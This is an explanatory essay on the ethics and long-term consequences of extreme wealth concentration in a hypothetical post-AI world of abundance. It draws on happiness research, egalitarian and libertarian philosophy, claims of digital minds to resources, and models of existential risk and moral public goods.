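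Even a weak concern can receive a lot of money when the budget is large. Suppose a government cares about two things, and its satisfaction with each rises with the logarithm of the amount spent on it. If one of them has a thousandth of the total weight, the government's best choice is to spend a thousandth of its budget on it, however large the budget is. That comes to $80 billion out of $80 trillion, or $6 trillion out of $6 quadrillion.

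So extreme income inequality doesn't have to leave anyone poor. But if one person gets 94% of the world's income, everyone else could still lose a lot, unless more money eventually stops making their lives better.

### Whether more money still makes rich people happier

In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. They used more than 450,000 answers from Americans to questions such as whether they had felt happy or worried for much of the previous day. If happiness levelled off this way for everyone, the owner's fortune would barely reduce other people's happiness.

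Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000*, found that average happiness rose with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it. He prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their phones to report how they felt at that moment, and collected about 1.7 million reports.

The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They found that happiness stopped rising with income only among the least happy 15% to 20% of people, at about $100,000. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rose faster above that income than below it. They concluded that the 2010 questions had really measured unhappiness. Most fairly happy people had given nearly perfect scores, so the questions couldn't detect whether they became any happier.

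Even the smaller plateau is doubtful. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointed out that the reanalysis had split the data at $100,000 in advance. When he estimated the shape of the curve from the data instead, he found only weak evidence that it flattened for anyone, and the data included few people with incomes above $200,000. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* also supports the logarithmic pattern. Its algorithms could have fitted a curve of any shape, and the one they fitted was close to logarithmic.

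The effect is small, however. According to Killingsworth and colleagues, the median person with a household income of $250,000 is only about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the median person with $15,000. The higher income is about 17 times the lower one, and an equal division would raise most people's incomes by about the same factor in the test case. If the logarithmic pattern held at every level and money caused the difference, dividing the owner's income equally would make each of ten billion people about five points happier.

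Happiness must level off at some income. The owner has about 160 billion times as much income as anyone else, which is 37 doublings. At 1.2 points per doubling, the owner would be 46 points happier than people who already live better than today's billionaires, and the scale may not have that much room left. If happiness levels off below the income that everyone in the test case has, the five points disappear.

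There is little evidence about very rich people. Killingsworth's later study, *Money and Happiness* (2024), compared 33,269 Americans with two wealthy groups, one of 49 people and one of 2,129. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* reports that people with low incomes rated their satisfaction with life just above 4 out of 7, while the wealthiest groups rated theirs close to 6. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and middle earners was much larger than the gap between middle and low earners. This counts against an early plateau in satisfaction, but the study doesn't show that money made the wealthy more satisfied.

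People may also care less about how much they have than about how many others have more. Within one country, a person's income and their rank in the income distribution are so closely related that it is hard to separate their effects in studies of Americans. Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026), in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, therefore compared more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. In 80% of the countries, rank predicted wellbeing better than either income or the gap between a person and those above them. Moving from the bottom to the top of a country's income distribution was associated with a rise of almost one point in how people rated their lives on a scale up to 10.

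If rank is what matters, the owner does little harm, because one person with 94% of the world's income pushes everybody else down by just one place. Dividing the fortune would move them up by only one. But abundance would do little good either, because growth can't raise everyone's rank. That could help explain the Easterlin paradox, which *Economic development and emotional well-being* describes as the finding that Americans' average life satisfaction showed no clear upward trend despite decades of growth.

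The evidence for rank is also mixed. When Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues left out differences between countries, such as spending on health, income itself mattered again. Rich countries can afford better hospitals, so some of the benefit of being rich may come through public services. When they adjusted incomes for household size, rank no longer had a clear effect. The effect of rank was also about 80% smaller in the countries where people were most active in civic life, so a society might be able to make people care less about rank.

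### Enough, priority and equality

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt would have found little wrong with the test case. He argued that it matters morally whether everyone has enough, but not whether some people have more than others. In his view, equality can't be the basic aim, because a society could achieve it by making everyone equally poor. Frankfurt wanted to reduce excessive affluence as well as poverty, and thought this would often reduce inequality, but he didn't value lower inequality for its own sake.

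A critic can reply that whether people have enough depends on what they want to do. Someone might have plenty for a wonderful life on Earth but too little to found a community on another planet, because the owner has bought all the suitable ones. Frankfurt could answer that nobody needs a planet. But people in the test case don't need most of what they have, so it's hard to say why they should have a claim to that much but no more.

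In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), Derek Parfit defined the priority view, on which benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. He compared being badly off to living at a high altitude, where people struggle to breathe because the air is thin and would struggle just as much if nobody lived below them. Similarly, on the priority view, how much a benefit matters depends on how well the recipient's life is going, regardless of how it compares with other people's.

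A supporter of the priority view would object to the test case only if the owner's resources could improve other people's lives. If an equal division would make each of the other ten billion people five points happier, their combined gains would outweigh the owner's loss, even though each gain would count for less than the same gain to a starving person.

Some egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, even when it has no bad effects. Parfit tested this belief by imagining two groups of people who don't know about each other. In one version, half the people have a wellbeing of 100 and half have 200. In the other, everyone has 140. The first version has the higher average, and nobody in it can envy or oppress the other half, so anyone who calls it worse because it is unequal must think inequality matters in itself.

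This belief faces what Parfit called the levelling down objection. Suppose an accident destroys the owner's fortune, so that the owner now lives just like everyone else. An egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that the accident improved the world in one way, although it made one person worse off and no one better off. The egalitarian can't answer the objection by adding that the accident made the world worse overall. As Parfit (2012) argued, we should reject a theory that gives an implausible account of what can make an outcome better, even if its overall verdict is sensible.

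In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that the accident would be an improvement in one way. He thinks people find this absurd because they assume that a situation can't be worse in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. He rejects this assumption, which he calls the Slogan.

One of Temkin's reasons comes from a problem Parfit raised. Suppose a policy uses up resources and changes who meets whom, so that different people live in the next century. Their lives are worth living, but poorer than the lives others would have had without the policy. The policy isn't worse for any of them, because they would never have existed without it, yet it seems to have made the future worse.

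Temkin's other reason is that people care about whether others get what they deserve. If a mass murderer escaped to a distant island and lived there in more comfort than the kindest people on Earth, who never found out, many people would think this was bad even though it harmed nobody. If they are right, some things are bad without being bad for anyone, and unfairness could be one of them. But someone can accept this about murderers and still doubt that it applies to an owner who has done nothing wrong.

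Temkin objects to inequality when people are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Most people in the test case would be in that position if the owner had inherited the fortune or been lucky. Abundance doesn't remove this objection and could strengthen it. If two people's wellbeing rises from 20 and 10 to 2,000 and 1,000, the gap grows from 10 to 1,000. Temkin agrees, however, that many would still prefer the second situation overall.

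However, Temkin and Parfit are concerned with how well people's lives go, not directly with how much money they have. If happiness levels off, the owner could have 160 billion times as much money as other people and be barely better off. Income would then be extremely unequal, but there would be little of the inequality that these egalitarians think is bad in itself.

### Power over other people

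The test case doesn't specify whether the owner can influence elections, courts or the police. Several philosophers think this question matters more than how much happier the fortune makes anyone.

In her 1999 article "What Is the Point of Equality?", Elizabeth Anderson criticised philosophers who want to compensate people for bad luck. *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), a response to her article, describes their ideal as a society where people's prospects differ only because of choices or faults for which they are responsible. Anderson thought justice should instead end oppression and let people live together as equals. On her view, someone could own any number of palaces as long as other people didn't have to flatter or obey them.

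Anderson would therefore object to what the money could buy, though she was less troubled by unequal incomes once everyone had what they needed to take part in society as an equal citizen. The owner has about 16 times as much income as everyone else put together, and could outbid them for every newspaper and political campaign. The law could forbid such purchases, but the owner could spend a great deal on getting it changed.

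The philosopher Philip Pettit goes further and objects to power over other people even if nobody uses it. He calls this domination. A traditional example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere, but he could at any time, so the slave has to stay on good terms with him.

Suppose the owner in the test case pays for everyone's splendid life as a yearly gift, and has never missed a payment. Everyone would report being happy in surveys, and Frankfurt would say they have enough, but Pettit would say they were unfree. They would have good reason to keep the owner pleased, and they would be more dependent because they had so much to lose.

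The best objection to Pettit is that somebody has to hold power, and a state strong enough to restrain the owner could also dominate people, as a bad singleton would. Pettit's solution is for citizens to control the state together, through elections and the right to challenge its decisions. They can do this with unequal incomes, but only if the owner can't buy the state or cut off their support.

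Ingrid Robeyns thinks the best protection is to limit how rich anyone can be. She calls this limitarianism, and has suggested a maximum of about $10 million per person. Two of her main arguments are that the money of the very rich could meet other people's urgent needs and that great fortunes undermine democracy.

The first argument doesn't apply in the test case, because nobody there has urgent needs. A limit of $10 million would also make no sense, since all ten billion people would be above it. Robeyns's argument about democracy still applies, but it supports a limit relative to what other people have, such as a thousand times the average. An opponent would reply that it's better to limit spending on politics and leave the rest of the fortune alone. That is less intrusive, but much harder to enforce when the owner can hide political spending in thousands of companies and charities.

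### Who may take the stars

Robert Nozick thought that a distribution is just if people acquired their property fairly and then exchanged it freely, however unequal the result. In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each choose to pay 25 cents extra to see Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain ends up $250,000 richer, and Nozick argued that people who didn't pay can't complain because they still have what was theirs. He would have no objection to someone getting rich by selling people things they wanted.

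But a fortune as large as the owner's might consist mostly of things that nobody had owned before, such as stars. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that people could come to own such things by working on them, provided they left enough, and as good, for others. Nozick interpreted this proviso to mean that taking something must not make other people worse off. He also thought it was unclear how much people come to own through their work. An astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars might own just the patch, the whole planet or the entire uninhabited universe.

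Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that a civilisation from Earth could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars if no other civilisation is in the way. If the owner took 99% of them, each of the other ten billion people could still have at least a million. That sounds like enough, though the remaining stars might not be as good if the owner had taken all the nearest ones.

On Nozick's reading, the owner could probably take even more than 99%. Nozick compares how well off people are when something is owned with how well off they would be if nobody owned it. Most people would never have travelled to a distant star, so they lose almost nothing when someone else takes it. A critic can ask why we should compare ownership with leaving the stars unowned rather than with dividing them equally. If the stars were divided equally, each person could sell their share to someone who did want to go.

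Parfit describes a similar case in which the wind blows more manna, or food from heaven, to some people than to others. He thinks it far-fetched that the people who get more own the extra just because it landed on them. Staking out the ground or working on the manna might give someone a claim under rules that people had already agreed on, but Parfit was asking what the rules should be. Sending a probe to a star takes more effort than catching manna, but the star is still a windfall. Nozick's argument about Chamberlain can't settle who should own a windfall, because it starts with people who already own their money.

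Even if the proviso allowed the owner to take the stars, other people might have a separate claim to compensation for the risks they ran while the owner developed the technology to get there.

### Incentives when machines do the work

Rawls's difference principle requires a society to choose the arrangement that makes the worst off as well off as possible, so it allows inequality only when it helps them. A surgeon may earn more than a cleaner, for example, if the higher pay persuades enough people to train as surgeons and the cleaner benefits from having them. Temkin points out that some people object to the principle because it allows huge gains for the rich in return for tiny gains for the poor, while others object because it forbids gains for the rich that leave the poor no better off.

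For Rawls, the owner's fortune is justified only if it makes the others better off than they would be under any other arrangement, even though everyone in the test case is already rich. The usual defence of inequality in today's economy is that large rewards get people to study, work hard, take risks and invent things. Once machines do all of that, nobody needs those rewards. The only incentive still needed is the incentive to save, because someone has to reinvest part of the output for the economy to keep growing.

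In the earlier tax example, a 10% tax on capital income paid non-owners 3 in the first year and 233 after 20 years. If a public fund owned the same capital and earned the same 30% return, it could pay non-owners 3 in the first year and reinvest the rest, because it would have no owners with living expenses. Its payments would reach about 357 after 20 years.

A private owner would therefore be better for non-owners only by investing more successfully than the public fund. In this example, the fund would have to earn less than 27.3% a year for private ownership to be better for them. It could, since politicians might choose bad investments or raid the fund before an election. But those are reasons to divide the capital among many investors, so that one person's mistakes don't affect everything, rather than leave nearly all of it to a single owner.

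The owner probably wouldn't need much of a reward for saving, because someone with 94% of the world's income would have trouble spending it and would reinvest most of it by default. The owner could still threaten to waste the fortune unless the government cut taxes. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to such incentives because the rich make the inequality necessary by refusing to cooperate without it. An owner who sincerely wanted to help the worst off, as a believer in Rawls's principle should, would keep investing without a tax cut.

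Rawls also puts equal basic liberties ahead of the difference principle, and he wanted people to have a fair chance of political influence whatever their wealth. He would reject leaving the fortune with one person if it let that person dominate politics, even if it made everyone else as rich as possible in the long run.

### When digital minds want a share

So far, "everyone" has meant ten billion humans. But the owner's machines might include digital minds that can feel pleasure and pain. If these minds work without pay until the owner deletes them, then not everyone is rich, and every objection based on poverty would apply again.

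Digital minds could also have stronger claims to resources than humans. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is far better than any human at turning resources into wellbeing. A digital mind might run thousands of times faster than a brain and so fit thousands of years of experience into one year. The energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year. Digital minds might also feel more intense pleasure, or never get bored with what they enjoy.

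Nozick had imagined a similar being, the utility monster, as an objection to utilitarianism. If a being always gains more wellbeing from resources than others lose by giving them up, giving it everything maximizes total wellbeing. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a simple utilitarian would have to let humanity die out once humans were no longer useful. If the owner in the test case were a super-beneficiary, the same utilitarian's only objection would be that the owner should have the remaining 6% too.

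Equal shares don't solve the problem, because digital minds could multiply until each share was enough to support one of them but too small to keep a human alive. A fund could instead spend its money wherever it did the most good, but it would then pay for a year of a digital mind's life rather than a day of a human's.

The priority view helps humans a little, because many super-beneficiaries would already be very well off. But some digital minds would be badly off by any standard. A company might delete each one as soon as a better version was available, so a mind that could have lived for centuries might last only a week.

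People could try to justify favouring humans by pointing out that states already spend far more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar arguments to justify racial oppression, and that digital minds who worked as our colleagues and advisers would belong to our communities too. Humans could also demand a large share because they have power, but that is close to the view that might makes right.

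Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would consider this 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything for themselves, because total wealth would be so great. Whether they would depends on how quickly people lose interest in having more. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of resources and total resources grow by a factor of 10^20, humans would get 80% of the possible gain in satisfaction. To reach 90%, resources would have to grow by a factor of 10^40, or satisfaction would have to level off.

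The proposed split is even more lopsided than the test case, but it needn't make individuals unequal. If ten billion humans shared 0.01% of the resources and 100 trillion digital minds shared the rest, each individual would have about the same amount. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary on the paper, argues that Shulman and Bostrom blur the difference between one being whose interests outweigh ours and a large population whose combined interests do. An egalitarian could welcome a large population having 99.99% of the resources and still object to a single being having that much.

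It would also be hard to keep the compromise once digital minds greatly outnumbered humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold it. They compare humans to groups that societies already choose to support at some expense, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. But if parents designed their children to be content with a smaller share, few people would think the children's consent made the smaller share fair.

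### Which objections survive abundance

Two changes to the test case show how much the objections to inequality depend on the owner's power. In the first, the ten billion people own the machines that support them and control the police and the courts. The owner's fortune consists of distant galaxies that nobody else can reach or use. Pettit and Anderson would have little to object to. Neither Rawls's difference principle nor the priority view would require any change, because nobody else could benefit from the galaxies. Temkin could still call this unfair if the owner's life went better than other people's, but that is a weak objection to a world in which everyone lives so well.

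In the second version, the owner commands the machines, and everyone else lives on the yearly gift. They are as rich as before, and would be just as happy if they trusted the owner. But if the owner died or lost interest, they could lose everything. This objection to extreme inequality holds however rich everyone becomes, and it doesn't depend on any disputed claim about happiness.

The objection that the owner's fortune is wasted on one person is harder to judge. It holds if wellbeing keeps rising with the logarithm of income, but not if people in the test case already have all they can enjoy. The evidence favours a logarithmic relationship at incomes up to a few hundred thousand dollars, but nobody has evidence about people who live better than today's billionaires. Some of those people might also want to use the resources for something other than their own happiness.

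If everyone is rich, including every being who can suffer, objections based on need disappear. A society could then answer the objection about power without dividing the whole fortune, by making sure that its owner could never take away what other people have. That might be hard to guarantee, because an owner with 94% of the world's income could afford a very large army.

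## How the distribution affects the value of the long-run future

Even if extreme inequality were fair, it could make the future worse. It might raise the chance that humanity dies out, or leave most of the resources in space to someone who uses them badly. These effects could matter more than anything inequality does to people alive today, because far more people may live in the future than now.

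Schmidt and Juijn (2021), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, judged inequality only by its consequences. They asked whether making incomes slightly more equal in rich countries would increase people's total wellbeing, now and in the future. To separate short-term effects from long-term ones, they discounted future wellbeing at three yearly rates. The table shows how much a unit of wellbeing counts at each rate.

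| Years from now | 5% (short term) | 0.2% (medium term) | 0% (long term) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 500 | almost 0 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 5,000 | almost 0 | 0.00005 | 1 |

They concluded that less inequality would be better at all three rates, although their evidence gets weaker as the period gets longer.

### Inequality in today's rich countries

In the short term, redistribution helps because money does more for people who have less. Schmidt and Juijn cite research in which life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, by about 0.3 points for each doubling. Happiness also rises with the logarithm of income in Killingsworth's data. Studies of rich countries find that people with the same income are less satisfied where inequality is higher, partly because they see inequality as unfair and trust one another less.

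Over several centuries, economic growth could matter more than how income is distributed. If each doubling of income adds 0.1 points to average wellbeing, a country that grows at 4% a year for 500 years ends up about 0.7 points happier than one that grows at 3%. A policy that made incomes more equal but slowed growth from 4% to 3% might do more harm than good.

Economists disagree about whether equality slows growth. Between 1994 and 2014, about as many studies linked inequality to faster growth as to slower growth. Schmidt and Juijn put most weight on a 2014 study by Federico Cingano, which used unusually comparable data from OECD countries, most of which are rich. A Gini coefficient lower by 0.01 was associated with about 0.15 percentage points more growth a year, enough to make a country about 16% richer after a century. But slower growth was linked to the gap between the poorest 40% and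 everyone else. Cingano found no sign that growth suffered when the very rich got richer, so the study provides little evidence that the kind of inequality Bostrom worried about slows growth.

For the very long term, Schmidt and Juijn focus on existential risk, which Bostrom defines as a risk of the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" for desirable development. They describe several ways inequality might raise this risk.

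Inequality could weaken the institutions that protect people from disasters. If rich people gain control of a government, they may use it to enrich themselves and neglect things that benefit everyone but that companies have little reason to provide, such as pandemic prevention. Matthew Kahn found in 2005 that more equal countries had lower death rates in natural disasters, after controlling for GDP. This supports the argument, although surviving a natural disaster may not be much like surviving a threat to all of humanity.

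Rich people might instead use their influence to make the world safer. Wealthy donors already pay for much of the research on existential risk, and the rich may care more about the distant future because they have fewer urgent needs. Schmidt and Juijn reply that a modest redistribution of income would leave plenty of wealthy donors. They also expect the industries that lobby most effectively, such as oil and weapons, to focus mostly on the short term.

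Inequality might also make conflict more likely by dividing people politically. Polarisation in the US House of Representatives has closely followed income inequality, with a correlation of up to 0.95 in some periods. But any two things that rise steadily for decades will be closely correlated, even if neither causes the other. The case that conflict raises existential risk is stronger, since countries in an arms race may use nuclear or biological weapons, or build dangerous AI too hastily.

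Inequality may also affect the long-run future through climate change. In recent decades, rich countries with more inequality have tended to emit more carbon, perhaps because people work longer hours and buy more to keep up with others. Climate change could contribute to wars over water and other scarce resources, though Schmidt and Juijn don't think it is the greatest existential risk. Robeyns (2025), in *Why Economic Inequality Should be Central to Strategies for the Future*, argues that humanity can't get much closer to sustainable development without tackling inequality, including extreme concentrations of wealth.

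The most speculative link is through people's values. More equal countries give more development aid and do better on an index of peacefulness. A society used to cooperating might also be wiser about new technology. But cooperative people may choose more equal policies, in which case equality would be a result of their values rather than the cause.

Growth could work in the opposite direction, because if equality makes economies grow faster, dangerous technology might arrive sooner. But growth also pays for vaccines and clean energy, so Schmidt and Juijn leave its overall effect open.

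Even a very small effect on existential risk could be important. If the risk this century is 15% and greater equality reduced it by a hundredth, it would fall by 0.15 percentage points, which is a lot when the whole future is at stake. An equally small increase in risk would be just as important, so this case for equality depends on whether equality lowers or raises the risk, and most of the evidence on that is correlational.

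Most of this evidence is about income after taxes and transfers within today's rich countries. Schmidt and Juijn largely leave aside inequality of wealth and inequality between countries, and no country in the data resembles a world where one person owns nearly everything. Some of the links might disappear in such a world. A singleton, for example, would have no rivals to enter an arms race with. But the richest person would have complete control, and humanity's safety would depend on how careful that person was.

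### Paying for what everyone values

If humanity survives, the distribution of wealth also affects what people spend it on. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers moral public goods, which are things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for them, such as an end to extreme poverty in distant countries. Everyone who cares about such a good benefits when somebody provides it, so each person is tempted to leave the cost to others.

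In Forethought's main example, 10 billion people have $100 trillion between them, and each person's satisfaction is:

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

Here x is what the person spends on basics, such as food and comforts. y is what they spend on personal projects that nobody else values, such as simulated copies of themselves. g is everyone's total spending on a shared good, such as new civilisations full of happy people. A person values a dollar spent on personal projects 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good, since 0.025 divided by 5 × 10⁻¹² is 5 × 10⁹.

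If one person owns everything, that person first buys basics. Once they have spent x dollars on basics, an extra dollar adds 1/(2√x) to satisfaction, which falls to 0.025 when x reaches $400. After that, a dollar adds more satisfaction when spent on personal projects, so the owner spends the rest on them. If everyone instead has $10,000 and decides alone, each person spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on personal projects for the same reason.

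Suppose that all 10 billion people agree to contribute equally to the shared good. For each dollar a person gives up, the shared good receives $10 billion, which adds 0.05 to that person's satisfaction. A dollar spent on personal projects would add half as much, so nobody spends money on personal projects. People buy basics only until the satisfaction from another dollar of basics, 1/(2√x), falls to 0.05, which happens at $100 per person.

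| | Basics | Personal projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Everyone is better off by their own standards in the last case than in the second. Each person's satisfaction is 505, compared with 260 if they don't coordinate.

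If N people share the wealth and coordinate, a dollar from each to the shared good adds N × 5 × 10⁻¹² to each person's satisfaction. This is more than 0.025 only when N is above 5 billion. The shared good would get nothing with 4.9 billion owners, but about $98 trillion with 5.1 billion.

The threshold depends on how much more people value their own projects than the shared good. Forethought thinks this ratio could plausibly be a few thousand or a few million, and less plausibly a few billion. If it were 5,000, then 10,000 owners would be enough, even if the other 99.9999% of humanity owned nothing. The calculation is therefore a strong argument against having one or a handful of owners, but not necessarily an argument for equality.

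Owners with very unequal wealth would also find it harder to agree. Suppose one person has $94 trillion and 10 billion others share the remaining $6 trillion. The others could agree to spend $500 each on the shared good, or $5 trillion in total. But the rich owner would have no reason to join them, because if everyone contributed the same proportion of their wealth, each dollar from the owner would bring in only about six cents from all the others.

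### Why coordination might need a government

An agreement to pay for the shared good could collapse because each person would do better by staying out. Someone who kept all $10,000 while everyone else contributed would have a satisfaction of 755 instead of 505. Funding for the shared good would fall by only $9,900 out of $99 trillion.

People could sign a contract that takes effect only if enough others sign it too. If everybody has to sign, one stubborn person can block it. If 90% is enough, each person may leave the signing to others. In one of Forethought's examples, 1,000 people could each pay $1 for a benefit worth $9 to them, but the contract took effect only about a third of the time. In another, with 100 million people and a benefit worth $900 to each, the chance of success was about 0.001%.

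Advanced technology might make the problem worse. People could alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, and then nobody could persuade them to pay for it. Forethought hasn't ruled out better voluntary arrangements, such as contracts with several rounds in which people can see who has already paid. But for now it thinks governments that can collect taxes are the best solution.

This is an argument for a singleton that taxes everyone and spends the money on what people vote for. Such a singleton could tax even the owner of $94 trillion. But if one person controlled the singleton, the taxes would do nothing for the shared good, because that person would rather spend them on personal projects.

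Several independent states might not be enough. Forethought gives the example of five states with 2 billion people each. If one state taxed only its own residents, each dollar a person paid would be part of a total of only 2 billion dollars, which is below the threshold. The states would have to tax their residents together, through a treaty or a singleton. If people valued personal projects only a million times as much as the shared good, each state could tax its residents separately.

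Coordination is useful only if people agree on something worth having. They might decide to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave huge regions of space empty. They might also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. A nationalist who values their country's success 100 times as much as a good that all of humanity shares would rather make an agreement with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide. People who share a goal are also easier to threaten as a group, because an enemy can threaten to do something they all hate.

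### When one owner would spend more

The result depends heavily on what people want. In the main example, people never lose interest in personal projects, however much they have spent on them. Forethought considers this plausible for very rich people, since other desires are easier to satisfy, but also examines other assumptions. The table shows the percentage of all wealth that goes to the shared good under each assumption, using simple numbers.

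| What people want | One owner | Equal shares, no coordination | Equal shares, with coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Less of each good as they get more of it | 20% | 0.25% | 96% |
| To spend a fixed 10% on the shared good | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A limited amount for themselves | 99% | 90% | 90% |

The second row assumes 100 people, each with satisfaction √x + 0.5√g, where x is now everything that person spends on themselves. A single owner soon has enough personal luxuries and starts to care more about the shared good. If 100 people divide the wealth, each still wants more luxuries and hopes somebody else will pay for the shared good. Equality without coordination is then much worse for the shared good than having one owner.

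In the third row, people spend the same fraction of their wealth on the shared good whatever it costs, so neither the distribution nor coordination makes a difference. Charitable giving now is similar, since people rarely give a larger share of their income when they learn that a charity is very effective. If people differed in how much they gave, the average would be the same for one owner as for many, but the outcome would be less certain with one owner.

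The last row is Forethought's example of a dictator who spends more on the shared good than a coordinated population would. Each person wants one unit for themselves and has no use for more except to spend it on the shared good. A dictator with 100 units keeps one and spends 99 on the shared good. Ten people with 100 units between them keep one each and spend 90. This assumes that they value the shared good too little to give up their own unit, even if everyone else did the same.

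However, the dictator's advantage in this case is always nine units. With 10,000 units to spend, the dictator would give 9,999 and the ten people would give 9,990. If people's personal wants were this limited, the distribution would hardly matter in a very rich world.

A dictator's wants might not be so limited. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) points out that someone might want to collect galaxies the way other people collect stamps. Even a dictator with moral aims could have mistaken ones, and might spend everything on temples to a favourite god.

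Forethought also describes a more unusual reason a dictator might fund shared goods. A large enough universe may contain many distant beings who make decisions in a similar way to the dictator. Choosing to fund a shared good would then be evidence that these beings are doing the same, although none of them can affect the others. This could make the choice worthwhile even for a dictator who cares much more about personal projects. But the dictator would have to accept this kind of reasoning and believe that such beings exist and share some of the dictator's values.

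### Whether permanent inequality is an existential catastrophe

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes outcomes in which humanity survives, even comfortably, but its potential is permanently and drastically reduced. Extreme inequality could become permanent if its beneficiaries could lock it in, but the definition doesn't specify how large a loss must be to count as drastic.

Suppose one owner controls 94% of the resources that humanity could ever reach, and everyone else uses the other 6% as well as possible. If value rises in proportion to the resources that people use well, the result depends on the owner:

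- If the owner wastes everything, the future has 6% of its possible value.
- If the owner's use is half as good as the best one, the future has 53%.
- If the owner fills the galaxies with flourishing civilisations, it has 100%.

The Gini coefficient could be the same in all three cases, yet only the first looks like an existential catastrophe. Permanent extreme inequality is therefore not a catastrophe by definition, but it makes one possible because nobody else can correct the owner's mistakes.

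The answer also depends on whether more resources always make the future better. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a society of a hundred billion happy, free people who live in peace and look after the natural world. Many people would consider this nearly as good as a future could be. If that is right, everyone else could build such a society with their 6%, and it would hardly matter if the owner wasted the other 94%, though it would matter if the owner used it to create suffering.

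### Bostrom's rule and its critics

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok for people who want to do as much good as possible from an impartial point of view. They should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Someone who followed this rule strictly would try to prevent inequality that destroyed most of humanity's potential, but would ignore milder inequality even if it lasted forever.

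MacAskill and Assadi argue that Maxipok can recommend the wrong choice. In their example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also permanently reduce the value of the future by 5% through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. If the best available future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Maxipok still recommends the world government because it makes survival more likely.

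They separate the effects of any such decision into two parts:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript 0 refers to what happens without the decision, and 1 to what happens with it. The world government raises P from P₀ = 0.99 to P₁ = 1 by preventing extinction, which adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the expected value. It also makes the future worse, lowering K from K₀ = 100 to K₁ = 95, which subtracts 1 × 5 = 5. It would be the better choice only if the risk of extinction without it were above 5%.

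The same calculation applies to inequality. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and an agreement to share power would raise the value of the future if it does from 50 to 60. The agreement would add 8 to the expected value without making catastrophe any less likely, so it would count for nothing under maxipok.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that there may be much more to gain from improving the future than from ensuring survival. He illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future that, if we survive, is only 10% as good as the best achievable one. Removing every threat to survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 80% × 90%, or 72%. He lists reducing the concentration of power as a promising way to improve the future, but admits that such work may be harder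 than preventing disasters.

Maxipok would still make sense if nearly all futures were either extremely good or almost worthless. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider several arguments for it. One is that any reasonably good society would eventually discover the best way to live, but an immortal dictator might never discover it or might not care. Another is that there is a limit to how good the future can be, and most surviving societies would get close to it. But there may be no limit to how bad a future can be, so some surviving societies could still be terrible. A third is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than most others, so only a society that finds it would achieve much. MacAskill and Assadi think we don't know enough to accept or reject this last claim.

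They also object to Dichotomy as a whole for two reasons. First, different groups might divide the resources between them. If one group uses 40% of the stars in the best possible way and the others waste the rest, the future has 40% of its possible value. Giving the first group another 1% of the stars would make the future better without preventing an existential catastrophe. Second, someone who doesn't know whether Dichotomy is true should usually give some weight to futures between the two extremes.

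Dichotomy is most plausible when wealth is extremely concentrated. Suppose each potential owner has a 40% chance of using resources well and otherwise wastes them. With one owner, the future is either perfect or worthless. With 1,000 equal owners who choose independently, it would almost certainly have between 35% and 45% of its possible value. The average is 40% in both cases, so spreading resources makes the future safer but no better on average, unless the owners also trade or coordinate. Real owners would probably share many of the same mistakes, so spreading resources would protect the future less than this example suggests.

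Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that MacAskill and Assadi criticise a stronger rule than the one Bostrom proposed. A rule of thumb can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer, so to show that people should abandon it, a critic would have to offer another rule that usually works better.

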